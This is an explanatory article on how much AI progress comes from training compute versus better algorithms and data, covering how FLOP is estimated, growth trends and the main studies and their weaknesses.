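# Training compute as a driver of AI progress, and the effect of slow training and release cycles

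## What training compute is and how its share of progress is measured

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. The largest training run with a public estimate took about 5e26 FLOP, or 5 followed by 26 zeros.

Since about 2010, developers have increased the training compute of their largest models several-fold each year, and the models have become far more capable. Many researchers concluded that compute was the main cause. Others now give more weight to better training data and algorithms, to reinforcement learning, or to the long reasoning recent models do before answering. The disagreement matters in practice because compute comes from chips, electricity and time, which outsiders can partly count and governments can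 restrict, whereas a better algorithm is knowledge, which is harder to count or restrict. How much progress depends on compute also affects what to expect if a developer trains more slowly or releases new models less often.

### Where the computation goes

A language model consists of parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts, and it often has hundreds of billions of them. The first stage of training, pretraining, has historically taken the most compute. The model processes trillions of tokens (short pieces of text or code) and learns to predict each one from those before it. The result is a base model. A developer may release several models made from the same base model, so a new release does not always involve a new pretraining run.

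Post-training is everything the developer then does to the base model before release, such as teaching it to follow instructions. It includes reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, such as mathematics problems with answers that a program can check, and each attempt receives a score. The developer then updates the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Training compute includes both pretraining and post-training.

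Inference compute is the computation used to run the finished model. A reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before its answer, uses far more per question than a model that answers at once. Inference compute does not count as training compute, but the compute used to generate a model's attempts during RL does.

Companies also run many experiments that never become products. Most public figures on training compute are estimates by Epoch AI, a non-profit institute that tracks the inputs to AI. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute for research and development and half for inference. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that most of OpenAI's 2024 research compute went to experiments and other research, and a smaller part to final training runs. The training compute of a released model is therefore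 much less than the total compute its developer used to develop it.

### Counting the operations

For any training run, the following identity holds:

training compute = number of chips × FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × run length

FLOP/s is the peak number of operations a chip can perform per second. Utilisation is the fraction of that peak a training run achieves, which is below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. A cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak of about 1e15 FLOP/s, has a combined peak of 1e20 FLOP/s and performs 4e19 at 40% utilisation. Over ninety days, or about 7.8 million seconds, that comes to roughly 3e26 FLOP. The 2025 essay *Slowdown After 2028* reaches about the same total from similar inputs for Grok 3 and GPT-4.5, which xAI and OpenAI trained in 2024. The argument for slow training starts from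 the fact that these factors multiply, so half as many chips running for twice as long would give the same total.

The inputs to this identity are seldom exact. Chips work faster on less precise numbers, so a FLOP in one run may not be equivalent to a FLOP in another. The essay doubles its estimate if the developers used an 8-bit format. The total also depends on utilisation. For xAI's Grok 4, Epoch AI estimates 246 million H100-hours and a cost of $490 million, largely from xAI's public statements, which Epoch describes as often vague. At 1e15 FLOP/s per chip, those hours amount to 3.5e26 FLOP if utilisation was 40% and 5e26 if it was about 56%.

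When the hardware is unknown but the model's design is public, a rule of thumb gives the compute of pretraining:

pretraining compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training requires per parameter for each token. Making the prediction takes one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more operations. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 16 trillion tokens, or about 40 per parameter. The rule therefore gives 6 × 4.05e11 × 1.6e13, or about 3.9e25 operations, close to the 3.8e25 that Epoch AI lists. In a mixture-of-experts model, which activates only part of the network for each token, only the active parameters count. The rule does not extend to RL, where compute depends on how many attempts the model makes and how long they are.

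### How large the runs are, and how fast they have grown

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard with figures as of November, reports that the training compute of frontier language models, those with the most training compute at the time, has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020 (90% confidence interval: 4 to 6). At that rate it doubles every 5.2 months. Developers achieved this by using more chips at once, better chips and longer training runs.

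The trend has been reasonably accurate. In 2024, Epoch AI extrapolated from GPT-3 (3e23 FLOP, May 2020) at 4 to 5 times a year, which gave 1e25 to 3e25 FLOP for March 2023. GPT-4 came out that month, and Epoch AI separately estimated its training compute at 2e25 FLOP. The table below gives Epoch AI's estimates for some well-known large runs.

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Main basis of the estimate |
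|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3e23 | Parameters and tokens |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1e25 | Hardware and run length |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0e25 | Hardware and benchmark scores |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8e25 | Parameters and tokens |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 4.6e26 | Hardware, run length, company statements |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5e26 | Scaled up from Grok 3, company statements |

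Grok 3 was the first model in Epoch AI's data to pass 1e26 FLOP of training compute. Some of the other figures are much less certain than they look in a table. Epoch AI lists GPT-4.5 at 6.4e25 FLOP and warns that this figure has low precision, while *Slowdown After 2028* suggests about 3e26, nearly five times as much.

For several closed models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, Epoch AI had too little information to use either formula, so it inferred the compute from benchmark scores. When it tried this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. These estimates also cannot be used as evidence that compute explains performance, because they were themselves inferred from performance.

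In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, a model more than a year old, as the largest known training run. No public estimate with a stated method appears to exist for the closed frontier models of 2026, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The identity gives a rough ceiling for the start of the year. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's capacity in December 2025 at the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s (90% interval 1.25 to 2.2 million). If OpenAI had devoted half of that to a single 90-day run at 40% utilisation, the run would have used about 2.7e27 FLOP, roughly five times the estimate for Grok 4. The true figure was probably lower, because much of a research budget goes to experiments. The growth rate of 5 times a year is therefore well supported up to mid-2025, but closer to an extrapolation after that.

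### Efficiency gains and effective compute

Models can improve with more training compute, but also with a better training recipe, such as a better algorithm or cleaner data. On a graph of capability against training compute, with compute on a logarithmic scale, the line for a fixed recipe slopes upward. If a new recipe needs only 1e25 FLOP to reach a capability that used to take 1e26, the line moves left by one tenfold step. This fall in the compute needed for a given capability is the efficiency gain, here a factor of 10.

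With the same shift, a developer who still uses 1e26 FLOP gets a better model than before, one that would have taken 1e27 under the old recipe. An essay in Epoch AI's newsletter defines effective compute as training compute multiplied by this efficiency gain, so it is always relative to an earlier recipe. Effective compute helps explain why the largest training run may not produce the best model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet assessments did not place it markedly above smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspect that Grok 4 lacked algorithmic improvements that other developers had.

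Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) is a recent example of reading an efficiency gain off such a graph. Magic, a company that develops coding models, trained a series of models of increasing size and fitted a curve of prediction error against compute. It then used the curve to find how much compute its recipe needed to match existing open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download). It reports needing 48 times less compute to match DeepSeek V4 Pro on private code, 45 times less on research papers and 127 times less on mathematics. For Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, the factors were 47, 35 and 15. These are a company's claims about its own product, but the spread still shows that the size of an efficiency gain depends on what one tests.

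It can also depend on where along the curve one measures. The simple picture assumes the old and new lines are parallel, but some innovations seem to help more at larger scales.

### Dividing the credit

Measuring efficiency gains in the same units as compute makes it possible to calculate each one's share of progress. Suppose that over some period training compute rose 100-fold and efficiency rose 10-fold, so effective compute rose 1,000-fold. Because the two factors multiply, the 1,000 can't be sensibly divided between them, but their logarithms add. In powers of ten, compute contributed 2 and efficiency 1 out of a total of 3, so their shares are two thirds and one third. A logarithmic scale is also suitable because capability has tended to rise by similar steps each time compute is multiplied by the same factor, not each time a fixed amount is added.

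The same arithmetic applies to compute itself. *Trends in AI* reports that the cost of training grows by a factor of 3.5 a year and the performance per dollar of AI chips by a factor of 1.49. Multiplied together, these give growth in compute of about 5.2 times a year. On the logarithmic scale, roughly three quarters of that growth comes from higher spending. In Epoch AI's longer record, higher spending also explains most of the growth since 2010.

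When the method is applied to AI progress as a whole, the result depends on an estimate of efficiency gains, which is highly uncertain. The Epoch AI essay gives a best guess of 10 times a year for training as a whole, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. With compute growing 5 times a year, the best guess implies that compute accounts for 41% of progress. Its share would be 70% at the low end of the interval and 29% at the high end, so the estimate doesn't settle whether compute drives most progress.

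### Measures of capability

All of this presupposes some way to measure capability. Four are in common use, and a change in the measure can change the conclusion.

Pretraining directly reduces **prediction loss**, usually measured as log-perplexity, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A model that was always certain and right would score 0, and one that always gave the right token a 50% probability would score 0.69 (in natural logarithms). Loss falls smoothly with compute and has no maximum score that models can reach.

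In November 2026 OpenAI published this figure for 13 of its base models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed set of code from its own codebase held out of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the series. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, reads the series as evidence from inside a closed laboratory that pretraining continues to improve.

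Loss has several limitations as a measure of progress. It covers only pretraining, as the blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are close together on OpenAI's graph, although GPT-5.2 came almost three years later and can do far more. Thezvi attributes most of that progress to post-training and the move to reasoning models. Loss is also hard to compare between companies, because their models divide text into tokens differently and learn from different data. Magic measures loss per byte of text, which corrects for the differences in tokens but not in data. OpenAI acknowledges that the held-out set was small, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of measurement. Loss also doesn't show which specific tasks a model can do.

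**Benchmarks** are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a score, and they come closer to what users care about. Once models answer nearly everything on a benchmark correctly, it can't measure further progress, so it is hard to follow a trend over many years with the same test. Developers can also tune a model to do well on a benchmark without improving it as much for ordinary use. The Epoch AI essay takes this as a reason to be more sceptical of estimates of fast efficiency gains, but only slightly, because models do carry over some of what they learn.

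**The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)** combines many benchmarks into one score, so that newer tests can take over when older ones stop being useful. By this measure, the frontier has advanced 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. A single score hides differences between skills. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists GPT-6 Astra first overall, at 166 to Claude Fable 5.1's 164, but on software engineering alone Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164. Any flaws in the benchmarks also affect the index.

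**Task time horizons** come from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, then estimates the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. The result is easy to understand because it is in hours. However, according to METR (2026), most of the tasks behind the original estimates took people 8 hours or less, so the values for the strongest models depend on very few tasks. When METR changed its set of tasks in January 2026, the estimates moved somewhat, and it redid them for only 14 of 33 models (METR, 2026). METR warns on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that it may measure some releases late or skip them.

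The measured gap between models also depends heavily on the chosen success rate. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists a time horizon at 50% success of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (with a confidence interval from 5 to 61 hours) and about 6 hours for GPT-5.2, so the newer model, Claude, seems twice as good. At 80% success, the horizons are 70 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6 and 66 minutes for GPT-5.2.

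### Past gains, present gains and a halt in compute

Arguments about compute often run together questions that need different evidence.

Using the kind of historical accounting described above, Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that increases in scale had produced about two thirds of the improvement in language models over the previous decade. That decade ended before reasoning models appeared.

Training compute's estimated share of progress from 2014 to 2024 may not hold in 2026, because developers may have changed how they divide compute between pretraining and RL, or the growth of training compute may have slowed. According to the Epoch AI essay from early 2026, capabilities had improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute. This is hard to confirm without public compute figures for the leading models, and present-day shares are more uncertain than historical ones.

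Compute's share of progress does not by itself show what would happen if compute stopped growing. If that share is 40%, progress would continue at 60% of its old pace only if efficiency gains carried on as before. They may not, since researchers find them by running experiments, which also take compute. A slowdown in compute growth is more likely than a complete stop. *Slowdown After 2028* calculates that if spending levelled off while chips kept improving, the compute of the largest training systems would grow by a factor of about 1.4 a year instead of 3.55. A commenter on the essay considered a harsher case, a freeze on hiring and on all growth in compute, and guessed with low confidence that the rate of algorithmic progress would take two or three years to halve.

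## The case that training compute still drives the frontier

Researchers who hold this view accept that algorithms and data have improved, but claim that training compute has grown so much more that it outweighs everything else at the frontier. They also claim that a developer without very large training runs can match older models cheaply but cannot overtake the newest ones. Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, an overview of the institute's research, opens with the sentence "The story of AI progress is dominated by scale." Most of the evidence comes from regressions, which fit a formula to the scores of many models to estimate how much compute, time and other factors each contributed.

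### Language models up to 2023

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that scale accounts for about two thirds of a decade's improvement. They collected test results for more than 400 language models from about 200 papers and their own evaluations, and had enough information to use 231 of the models. The tests measured prediction loss on three long-established text datasets, so the analysis covers only pretraining.

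They started from a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and its data:

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that remains however large the model is, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. To account for a model's date, Ho and colleagues multiplied N and D by factors that grow exponentially with time, so that a parameter or token in a 2023 model could count for more than one in a 2014 model. If newer models have lower loss than their size and data predict, these factors are estimated to grow faster.

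In this method, efficiency is whatever size and data do not explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) likens it to the Solow residual, the growth that capital and labour do not explain, which economists use as an estimate of technical progress. Such a residual combines several effects. Ho and colleagues acknowledge, for example, that they cannot distinguish better data from better use of the same data.

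They compared about 90 versions of the formula and chose one that predicted the loss of held-out models well. Extrapolated from 2014 to 2023, the efficiency gain it estimates is about 22,000-fold. Physical training compute grew about a million-fold over the same years, so effective compute grew about 22 billion-fold. Compute contributed 6 of those 10.3 orders of magnitude, or 58%. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) restate the growth in compute as seven orders of magnitude, which would make compute's share 62%.

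Ho and colleagues also divided the credit with Shapley values, a method from game theory. They swapped a new model's parameters, data and efficiency into an old model one at a time and recorded how far each swap lowered the predicted loss. Because the result depends on the order of the swaps, they averaged over all orders. By this method, scaling up models and data accounts for 60–95% of the gains and algorithms for 5–40%. The low figure for scaling comes from the step between a 2012 recurrent network and a 2016 LSTM (an improved recurrent network). The high figure comes from the step between a 2018 transformer, the design behind today's language models, and GPT-2 in 2019. Ho and colleagues think the share of algorithms fell because spending on compute rose so quickly, since they found no sign that algorithmic progress slowed.

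The 22,000-fold figure is an extrapolation, and no pair of models in the data shows a gain of even 10,000-fold. Ho and colleagues call the extrapolation naive, partly because some innovations help only large models. The preprint of *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimates that the compute needed to reach a given loss halves every 5 to 14 months (95% interval), while the conference version gives a wider range of about 2 to 22 months (90% interval).

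Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, also pointed out that developers do not choose their compute at random. A team's choice may depend on the quality of its training recipe, which the data do not fully record, so the regression can attribute the effect of that quality to the wrong factor. According to Gundlach and colleagues, correcting for this may cut the estimated efficiency gain by about a factor of ten. That would slightly strengthen the case for compute by raising its share from 58% to 64%.

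### 809 models from 2022 to 2025

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, asked the same question about more recent models, and added a possibility that Ho and colleagues had not considered: leading developers may owe their position to proprietary techniques. Their sample contains 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They measured capability by the score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects, after correcting for lucky guesses. Their regression has this form:

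log-odds of the score = constant + β × log₁₀(training compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers. A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, and 84.6% has log-odds of 1.7. The scale accounts for how much harder points are to gain as a score nears the 100% limit.

The period and developer effects are fixed effects, which are constants that the regression adds for every member of a group to account for whatever the members share that the data do not describe. All models from late 2024, for instance, receive the same period effect, which captures techniques that had spread through the field by then. All Google models receive the same developer effect. If two models share both period and developer, the regression can attribute a difference in their scores only to compute or to the remainder, which covers anything specific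 to one model.

The estimate of β is 0.79, so ten times the compute would take a model from 50% to about 69%. Dividing another effect by β gives the number of tenfold increases in compute that would have the same effect. The period effect is 0.69 higher in the last part of the sample than in the first, which is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(0.69/0.79), or about 7.5. Mertens and colleagues conclude that shared progress made compute 7.5 times more effective over the sample period.

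Differences between developers were larger. DeepSeek used its compute 2.3 times as efficiently as a group of small developers, and Microsoft about 61 times as efficiently. Even with developer and period held constant, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much out of their compute as models at the 10th.

To see what moved the frontier, Mertens and colleagues compared the best model from the first period in their data, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best from the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, and they estimate that compute grew by a factor of nearly 5,000. They also studied catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to match an existing capability, by comparing the smallest models from major developers that scored at least 15%. The table shows their breakdown of both changes in log-odds, rounded.

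| Contribution | Best model: Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Smallest model above 15%: Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared efficiency gain | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

The two columns show nearly opposite results. At the frontier, compute accounts for more than the whole rise, because it also had to offset GPT-4.5's use of compute, which was unusually inefficient by OpenAI's standards. At the 15% level, compute fell 50-fold while the score rose slightly, and shared progress and developers' own techniques contributed about equally. With small developers included, the compute needed to reach 15% fell by a factor of about 8,000. Looking only at how much less compute it now takes to match earlier capabilities therefore exaggerates how much algorithms contribute at the frontier.

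At the frontier, compute grew by 3.70 powers of ten and shared efficiency by 0.88, so on a logarithmic scale compute accounts for about 81% of their combined growth. This is within the 80–90% that Mertens and colleagues report for the frontier, but their figure measures something different. It is based on the share of each top model's score that their regression attributes to compute, which was 77% for Llama 2 70B and 88% for GPT-4.5. Their abstract calls this a share of "performance differences", but MIT FutureTech's *3 Questions* (2026), a short notice about the work, more accurately calls it a share of performance. Compute explains only 32% of the differences in score across all 809 models, and 45% among major developers.

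*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) also supports the compute view. It estimates the best performance that models with a given amount of pretraining compute can reach after post-training. For most tasks, this limit rises with the logarithm of compute and has stayed stable over time, which leaves less room for efficiency gains at a fixed budget. For mathematical reasoning, however, the limit has moved. Mertens and colleagues find a similar but milder pattern. When they replace MMLU-Pro with hard mathematics problems, the shared efficiency gain rises from 7.5-fold to 11-fold, but compute remains the largest factor at the frontier.

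Mertens and colleagues infer from this that no company or country is likely to keep a lead in frontier AI without access to rapidly growing compute. They also expect frontier progress to slow, perhaps significantly, if compute growth slows.

### Compute, release date and the length of tasks

The compute view can also be tested on METR's time horizons, the length of task that a model completes half the time. *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared these horizons with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute and found that models with ten times the compute had horizons about five times as long. The fit was loose, with compute accounting for 73% of the variation between models (R² = 0.73). Across just four GPT models the fit was better, but ten times the compute went with a horizon only 3.2 times as long.

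The post also reports that release date, surprisingly, predicts task length better than compute does. This counts against the compute view. For example, Qwen2 72B took about as much training compute as the older GPT-3.5 but has a much longer horizon. The factor of five therefore reflects both more compute and whatever else improved in the meantime. One reader replied that the comparison between date and compute was unfair to compute because METR mostly tests frontier models. In a sample of well-designed models of many sizes, the reader argued, compute would vary more independently of date and might predict horizons much better. The author later judged the data no longer relevant because reasoning models had lengthened horizons faster and compute figures for most of them were missing.

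Confounding affects every estimate in this literature. Frontier models have grown larger each year while methods have improved, so compute and release date rise together, and a regression on frontier models alone can't reliably separate the effect of compute from that of better methods. Epoch AI listed this among the main limitations of the 2024 study.

One way around the problem is to compare models of different sizes that were released together and trained with essentially the same algorithms. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) did this in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* for two model families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They plotted time horizon against compute, both on logarithmic scales, and found that straight lines with a common slope fit all 30 data points fairly well, with an R² of 0.906. The R² rose to 0.949 after they corrected for the balance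 between data and model size, which varied because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text.

This is better evidence that compute itself matters, because neither date nor algorithm varies within a family. The evidence is still limited, because there are only two families, the line flattens somewhat for the largest models, and most of the horizons are estimates from other benchmarks. Whitfill and colleagues do not consider the result decisive. The result also can't show how much of the historical rise in horizons came from compute, since a steep slope is compatible with large gains from algorithms too.

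Their theoretical argument is more ambitious, since it makes compute responsible for much of the algorithmic progress too. In their model, the growth rate of the horizon is

γ × (growth rate of training compute + growth rate of efficiency)

where γ is the slope from the family comparison. They then assume that efficiency gains come from experiments and that compute is the only scarce input to those experiments. In the long run, efficiency then grows in proportion to experimental compute. If compute of both kinds grows half as fast, so does the horizon. Confounding matters much less on this account, because the passage of time contributes nothing on its own. But the conclusion depends on the assumption about experiments, which Whitfill and colleagues themselves call contestable. If skilled researchers, human or artificial, can find better algorithms without more compute, it fails.

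Extrapolating from small-scale experiments, Gundlach and colleagues argue that most of the efficiency gains in the period up to 2023 came from innovations whose benefit grows with scale. Because the compute used in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year, these innovations would have appeared to improve every year even if nobody had discovered anything new. The gains that seem to come from the passage of time would then come largely from increased compute.

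### Weak points in the recent estimates

The 5,000-fold growth in compute depends on an uncertain estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute. OpenAI has not published the figure, so Mertens and colleagues used estimates of the model's size and the amount of training data from LifeArchitect.AI, a website that compiles them. These imply about 4e27 FLOP, eight times the compute of the largest training run that Epoch AI lists. The cluster of 100,000 H100s described earlier would need more than three years to perform that many operations. Other estimates are far lower.

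The efficiency gain is also uncertain. When Mertens and colleagues restrict the regression to the 61 larger models from major developers, the slope for compute falls from 0.79 to 0.47, and their conversion formula gives a shared gain of about 51-fold. For all 122 models from major developers, the formula gives only about 2-fold, and the underlying estimate is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The table below shows how compute's share, measured against the shared efficiency gain alone, depends on both choices.

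| Estimate of GPT-4.5's compute | Growth since Llama 2 70B | Compute's share if efficiency rose 7.5-fold | Compute's share if efficiency rose 51-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4e27 FLOP (LifeArchitect.AI) | 5,000-fold | 81% | 68% |
| 3e26 FLOP (*Slowdown After 2028*) | 380-fold | 75% | 60% |
| 6.4e25 FLOP (Epoch AI, low precision) | 80-fold | 69% | 53% |

Compute's share is more than half in every cell, but every cell starts from Llama 2 70B, which was not at the frontier in 2023. GPT-4 came out in March of that year and was trained with an estimated 2.1e25 FLOP, more than 20 times as much as Llama 2 70B. From GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, compute grew about 14-fold, using the middle estimate for GPT-4.5. Compute's share would then be 57% with the smaller efficiency gain and 40% with the larger. Growth of 5,000-fold is also hard to reconcile with the general trend of fivefold growth a year, which would have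 increased frontier compute about 50-fold over the whole sample period.

Mertens and colleagues anticipated doubts about the LifeArchitect.AI figures and repeated the analysis without them. In that version, the best model of the last period is DeepSeek V3, with a score of 73.2%, and compute is still the largest contributor to the gain, at +1.5 in log-odds. However, an error in the published breakdown weakens this result. The parts add up to +1.2, but the stated total is +2.5 and the two scores imply about +1.8.

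Their estimate of DeepSeek V3's training compute, about 6e25 FLOP, also has a problem. DeepSeek V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which about 37 billion are active for any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The estimate matches the rule of thumb applied to all the parameters. Applying it to only the active ones gives about 3.3e24 FLOP, roughly four times the compute of Llama 2 70B. At a slope of 0.79, that difference would account for about 0.5 of the 1.8, not 1.5. This is only a rough indication, because correcting every mixture-of-experts model in the sample would also change the slope, but on this comparison compute is no longer the main cause.

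The results changed little when the three periods were replaced with quarters, and then with a smooth trend over months, to check whether the dates of particular companies' model releases had distorted them. Changing the curve that relates scores to compute also made little difference. When β was allowed to vary between periods, it rose slightly, but not by a statistically significant amount, so there was no sign that additional compute had begun to bring smaller returns. These tests support the claim that models with more compute score higher, other things being equal, but they do not address how much compute the best models used.

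The sample also stops in March 2025. It excludes ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, because the data did not record the compute those models use while answering. When Mertens and colleagues added them back, frontier progress depended less on scale, although scale remained the largest factor. Since March 2025, nearly all leading models have become reasoning models, and at least one of them, GPT-5, probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5. The regression therefore describes the last years of an earlier way of building models, and applying it to 2026 is an extrapolation.

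Even a perfectly measured slope would not explain a given year's progress. The slope gives the improvement from a tenfold increase in compute, but compute's actual contribution also depends on how much it grew that year. If the largest run only doubled, a slope of 0.79 would add about 0.24 to the log-odds, and efficiency gains could easily add more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates efficiency gains of 2 to 6 times a year. Even that range, which is narrower than Epoch AI's, leaves compute's share of progress in a typical recent year anywhere between 47% and 70%.

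## The case that better data and algorithms now do more

Critics of the compute view point to the year leading up to early 2026. According to Anson Ho's Epoch AI essay, discussed earlier, capabilities improved that year without much growth in training compute. If so, most of the year's rise in effective compute must have come from efficiency gains, through better algorithms or data. Ho's best guess is that efficiency improves tenfold each year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50 times.

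At the guessed rate of tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. The two models' designs do not look different enough to account for that. Ho thinks better data explains much of the gap, along with innovations whose benefit grows with scale. He considers data the likelier explanation for gains in a year when compute barely grew.

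### Estimating the yearly rate

Researchers estimate efficiency gains in two main ways. One is to choose a score, find each model that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and measure how fast the required compute fell. The other is to fit an equation relating capability, compute and time across many models.

A 2025 estimate in Epoch AI's list directly tracks the compute needed to reach a given level of performance, using models released from 2023 to 2025. Its author combined Epoch AI's compute figures with an Artificial Analysis index that averages ten benchmarks. For each of a series of thresholds on the index (5, 10, 15 and so on), he identified the successive record lows in the compute used to reach it and fitted a straight line to their logarithms against release date. The median slope implied that the compute needed fell 16-fold a year (1.21 powers of ten).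 An average giving more weight to the thresholds he trusted most implied a fall of nearly 60-fold (1.76 powers of ten). Taking other evidence into account, he settled on 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B. The newer model used roughly a tenth as much training compute, but it scored higher than the older one when it reasoned before answering.

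The weakness of this method is that each line passes through only a handful of models. Most thresholds gave gains between about 5-fold and 200-fold a year, but one gave 30,000-fold. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used around a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to 5^12, or about 244 million, over a year. A more plausible explanation is that xAI had used its compute inefficiently.

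Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, took the statistical route. They first needed a measure of capability that covers several years, so they combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks with this formula:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the capability of the model and D is the difficulty of the benchmark. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, so a model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The constant α describes how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. Epoch AI uses a rescaled version of this measure for its Capabilities Index. The formula doesn't include dates or compute, so the capability scores don't depend on any assumption about what drives progress.

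Ho and Denain's team then related capability to training compute F:

C = k × ln F + b

Here k is the capability gained from more compute, and b is the quality of the recipe. To avoid confounding, they estimated k only within families of models that share a recipe. They then calculated b for each frontier model, leaving out distilled ones, and found that it rose by 0.297 a year. With an average k of 0.168, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. The result depends heavily on which family supplies k:

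| Family used to estimate k | k | Yearly efficiency gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5-fold (2 to 10) |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4-fold (1 to 10) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20-fold (7 to 50) |

In the equation, a low k means that compute contributes little, so the recipe must account for more of the observed progress. Ho and colleagues could not explain why k was so low for Llama 3.1, and they trust that estimate less.

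In the same study, frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year, and it would have risen by about 0.3 with compute held fixed. On these figures, efficiency gains would account for slightly more than half of frontier progress. This estimate is rough because the fixed-compute figure could lie anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5, which puts the share between 18% and 91%.

### Unequal developers

Many statistical estimates assume that every developer has equally good software at any given date. The 2024 study of language models up to 2023 made this assumption, so it is subject to Whitfill's criticism that developers choose their data and compute to suit their own recipe.

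The resulting error can go in either direction. If the firms with the largest datasets also have the best algorithms, the regression attributes some of the algorithms' effect to dataset size and underestimates the efficiency gain. But a firm with better algorithms may see no need for a huge dataset, since it can lead the market without one. Large datasets then go with weaker algorithms, so the regression underestimates the value of data and overestimates the efficiency gain.

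Whitfill suspects the estimate is too high. Experiments that hold the training recipe fixed give an exponent of about 0.37 for the effect of data on loss, but the 2024 study found about 0.04. The rate of progress is the yearly improvement divided by this exponent, so if the exponent is nine times too small, the rate is nine times too large. Epoch AI interprets this as a correction to the growth rate, which would reduce a threefold yearly gain to about 13%. Whitfill calls his figure a first pass because the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. The 2024 study attributes the difference to the scale of the models in its data.

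He also simulated the problem using the dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 study. With true progress set at 45% a year, the regression gave an estimate of 16.5% when better algorithms tended to go with larger datasets (a correlation of 0.5) and 93% when they tended to go with smaller ones (−0.5). These figures depend on how much he assumed developers differ.

The Rosetta Stone study partly avoids this bias because the recipe does not vary within a model family. However, its estimate of k comes from only twelve models, all made by Meta. Tracking the model that reached each score with the least compute also does not assume that developers are equally efficient, but a single unusually efficient model or one wrong compute figure can determine the trend.

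### Why catching up is faster than leading

Fast catch-up progress does not show that the frontier advances equally fast. Researchers can observe catch-up directly because someone has trained a model that matches an earlier one with less compute. To measure frontier progress, they need to know how good a model the old data and algorithms would have produced with today's compute. Developers rarely train that model, so researchers have to extrapolate.

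A developer that follows also has help that the leader lacked. It knows that the capability is achievable, and may know roughly how. It can also train its own model on the outputs of the stronger one, which is called distillation. In an early example that Epoch AI cites, DistilBERT kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, with 3% of BERT's training compute. By the usual accounting, this is an efficiency gain of more than thirtyfold. But distillation mostly reduces the compute needed for existing capabilities, and does not by itself produce a model better than the teacher.

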